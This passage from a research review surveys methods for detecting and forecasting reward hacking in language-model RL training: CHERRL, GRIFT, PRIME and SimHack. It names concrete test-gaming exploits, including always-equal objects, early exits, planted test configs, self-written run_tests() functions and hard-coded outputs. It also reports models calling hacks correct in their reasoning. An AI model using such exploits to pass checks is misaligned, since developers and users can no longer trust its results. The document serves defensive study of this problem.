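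Answer length can change in either direction. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies training in which a teacher model scores a student model's own answers. In one setting, the highest-scoring answers were more often correct and tended to be shorter. In another, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. In the maths experiment by Wang, Pham and colleagues, hacks and honest answers differed little in length. Hacks averaged 1,538 characters and honest answers 1,461 at step 5, but by step 10 hacks averaged 1,417 and honest answers 1,496.

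Both a successful exploit and honest learning could produce a sudden rise in reward. The rise from an exploit can also be small, since few answers use it at first. The team behind CHERRL, the environment with planted flaws, tested a language model as a monitor by giving it three answers from each of 16 points in training. It missed the gaming in three of six runs. When also given the training scores, it missed the same three runs and dated the onset of gaming in the other three less accurately.

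A training curve can also become less informative when developers act on it. If they penalize long answers or high KL divergence, training favours exploits that keep answers short or KL divergence low. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* raises this problem for any diagnostic that developers use as a penalty or a signal to stop training.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Wang, Hao and colleagues, who built CHERRL, also developed an agent that searches a training log for the onset of gaming. The agent is given the prompts, answers and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears, and then examines more closely the steps where it begins to spread.

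The best version was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs with gaming. Of those, 82 came from the run with the format shortcut, where the reference onset moves by up to 142 steps depending on the choice of thresholds. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by a total of 198 to 420 steps. One of them dated a self-praise shortcut 302 steps too early because it mistook longer answers for the exploit.

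In these results, agents could often tell from the logs of a finished run when gaming began. The results don't show whether an agent can warn of gaming while a run is still in progress, and they give no false-alarm rate. CHERRL included two runs in which the planted shortcut never spread but did not test the detectors on them.

GRIFT, a method from Wang, Pham and colleagues, instead classifies individual answers by their gradient fingerprints. For each answer, it calculates how a small set of added weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. It compresses this gradient into a vector of 1,024 numbers and scales the vector to a standard length. A clustering algorithm then divides the answers into two groups. A language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects the 16 most typical answers in each group and decides which group contains the hacks.

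On the logic and programming tasks, GRIFT scored an F1 of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the truncation test TRACE. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on programming. The next table gives more detail for maths. Its last two columns use the same check as the TRACE experiments, which swaps the leaked answer for a wrong one.

| Training step | F1 score | Honest answers in the "hacking" group | Honest answers in the "honest" group |
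|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 36% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 34% | 82% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 23% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 4.5% | 47% |

At step 5, more than a third of the answers GRIFT flagged were honest. On the programming task, only about 9% of flagged answers were honest, but more than 40% of the answers in the "honest" group were hacks. The collapse at step 20 came when 92% of answers were hacks. The clustering algorithm always makes two groups and tends to make them similar in size, so it works poorly when nearly all answers are of one kind. The same problem could arise at the start of gaming, when hacks are rare.

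Early detection was still useful. The team stopped training at step 10, when the model solved 30.5% of the maths problems honestly. They then fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, using GRIFT to filter out suspected hacks. This raised the figure to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for randomly chosen answers. On the programming task, filtering with GRIFT raised honest accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while random selection lowered it to 15.9%.

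### What a model can explain before it cheats widely

GRIFT identifies hacks after they happen. Beigi and colleagues try to forecast hacks from a model's ability to explain how its tests can go wrong, an ability they call PRIME.

The training reward was the share of tests a program passed from an incomplete set. Three exploits could pass these tests without solving the problem: returning an object that compares as equal to anything, making the program exit early, and adding a configuration file that the testing tool loads. A complete set of tests, not used in training, served as the gold reward.

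At each checkpoint, the team showed the model the same collection of cheating solutions and asked three questions about each:

- Does the solution solve the problem?
- Would a limited evaluator accept it?
- Is there a concrete mechanism by which it could pass while failing the task?

Two other language models rated the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three replies were rated 4 or higher. Clear and specific replies get higher ratings, and the raters did not see the test results, so a reply that confidently misjudges whether the solution works can still get a high rating.

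The model's replies to the three questions passed the team's threshold in order, at about step 27 for correctness, step 47 for the evaluator's verdict and step 103 for the mechanism. The combined score reached 0.35 at step 124, the warning used in the first table. Beigi and colleagues did not choose 0.35 in advance, but they report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events.

The PRIME score is useful only if it improves on predictions made from the current hack rate alone. To test this, the team took 200 checkpoints from before the onset of gaming, grouped them by PRIME score and current hack rate, and recorded each group's average hack rate 20 steps later.

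| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Medium PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high PRIME score went on to hack more than checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score. This is the best evidence that the score can predict gaming. But the groups are broad, and the score and the hack rate both rise during training, so the high-scoring checkpoints in the under-5% group may simply be the later ones, where the rate is already 4% and climbing. Comparing checkpoints at the same training step would help rule this out.

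The score forecasts when an exploit becomes common, not when the model first uses it. In an example from the paper, the model was already returning the always-equal object at step 40 and, in its reasoning, treated this as a correct solution. Across a fixed set of hacks, the share that the model defended as correct in its reasoning fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200. So a model can start exploiting a test before it can explain why the exploit is wrong.

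The score also gives some indication of how severe gaming will be. It reached 0.10 in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.62 in the one with 7 billion and 0.78 in the one with 14 billion, and the share of final answers that were hacks rose from 8% to 48% to 65%. But an instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest score, 0.82, and a hack rate of 48%, so the same score doesn't imply the same amount of gaming in different models.

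Beigi and colleagues also found that a high score can be a false alarm. At step 180, they copied the model and continued training the copy on the gold reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The score therefore measures how ready the model is to exploit a flaw, but actual hacking also depends on whether the reward still has the flaw.

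### Simulating a run before it starts

The PRIME score requires checkpoints from the run itself. Deng and colleagues try to forecast gaming before a run begins, using a simulator called SimHack. They define a training recipe as the starting model, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per prompt.

The study covers two loopholes in LeetCode programming problems. In one, the prompt names the function that will check the solution, run_tests(), but doesn't include its code. If the model writes its own function with that name, the checker runs it, so the model can write a test that always passes. In the other, the checker accepts any program that passes the examples in the prompt, so the model can hard-code their outputs.

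SimHack doesn't simulate a neural network. It represents each prompt by three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and repeats three operations:

1. Select the prompts that the recipe would use at this step.
2. Draw the planned number of answers to each prompt from its three probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities of every prompt, including those not selected.

If S is a prompt's current set of probabilities and B is the batch of sampled answers, the update has the form

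new S ∝ α(B) × S + β(B)

The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds changes caused by the sampled answers. Both depend on how each answer's reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, as in GRPO. SimHack also learns how strongly a correct answer or a hack on one prompt affects the other prompts.

The program applies the update to log-odds to keep the probabilities valid. Suppose a prompt starts with 20% correct answers, 1% hacks and 79% other answers. If training raises the log-odds relative to "other" by 0.5 for a correct answer and by 3 for a hack, the odds grow by factors of 1.65 and 20. The new probabilities are 25% correct, 15% hacks and 60% other.

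The study includes 325 training runs over 33 recipes, with more than 19 million sampled answers. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, simulating each 100 times. To compare these forecasts with forecasts from real runs, they also trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. In each comparison, they used five of the ten runs to predict the onset in the other five.

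| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting an early onset (the 20th percentile) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulation did better than real runs of the recipe being forecast, probably because onset varies a great deal between runs of the same recipe, which makes the median of five runs a noisy estimate. SimHack's advantage nearly disappears in the last row, although a developer who wants to stop before gaming starts may care most about early onsets.

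One of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both had an error of exactly zero on it, most likely because its runs never reached 50% hacks, so the last training step was recorded as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

### What brings gaming forward

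The onset depended on the training recipe as well as the starting model. In the data from Deng and colleagues, a policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach 50%. Sampling more answers per prompt made the onset earlier, which makes sense because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of answers, a group of 16 contains it 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 contains it 6.2% of the time.

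Starting with easy prompts also tended to make gaming start earlier, so the team used SimHack to look for safer orderings. They designed orderings by hand, picked the four that did best in simulation, and trained real models on them. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four baseline orderings, and the share of correct, honest answers before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. But one baseline put the most easily hacked prompts first and another put easy prompts first, so the improvement over a random order may have been smaller. The new orderings delayed gaming but did not prevent it.

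SimHack's accuracy on other kinds of exploit is unknown. The study covers two loopholes and two small models, and all eight recipes in the main test used the same loophole. The recipes also drew on the same pool of prompts as the reference runs, so SimHack had already learned how those prompts affect one another. The method also needs a reliable way to label hacks, so it can't be used for exploits that nobody has identified.

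SimHack takes little compute to run once fitted, but preparing it takes much more. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, nearly as much as three runs of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities for the main loophole took 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million in total, while a typical run of the larger model samples about 50,000. SimHack therefore makes more sense for comparing many recipes than for checking one.

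### Whether these predictors contain a measure of slack

Most of these methods track the exploit or the model's knowledge of it, rather than how much optimization exceeds what the task requires.

| Method | Main information used | Does it need examples of the exploit? | Slack measure included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERRL's log-reading agent | Changes in answers and scores during a run | No | None |
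| GRIFT | The direction of each answer's gradient | No, but someone must label 32 answers | None |
| PRIME score | The model's explanations of cheating solutions | Yes | None |
| SimHack | Rates of correct answers and hacks on each prompt, and data from earlier runs | Yes | Headroom, indirectly |

GRIFT is furthest from a slack measure. It scales every gradient to the same length, so it keeps only the direction, whereas KL divergence keeps only the size.

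SimHack comes closest because it starts from each prompt's honest success rate, and therefore from the prompt's headroom. But it also uses the exploit rate and the learned effects between prompts, so its accuracy doesn't show how much headroom contributes. SimHack does not track KL divergence, although some of the training runs in the dataset had different KL penalties.

These methods don't use divergence, but it could still have predictive value, because none of the studies tested whether adding it would improve a forecast. The SimHack data, which Deng and colleagues plan to release, would allow a related test. A researcher could refit the simulator with each prompt's true success rate but the same average exploit rate for every prompt, then refit it with the true exploit rates and an average success rate. If the forecasts stayed accurate only with the true success rates, their accuracy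 would depend mostly on headroom. If they stayed accurate only with the true exploit rates, a developer would need to know the exploit to forecast when gaming begins.
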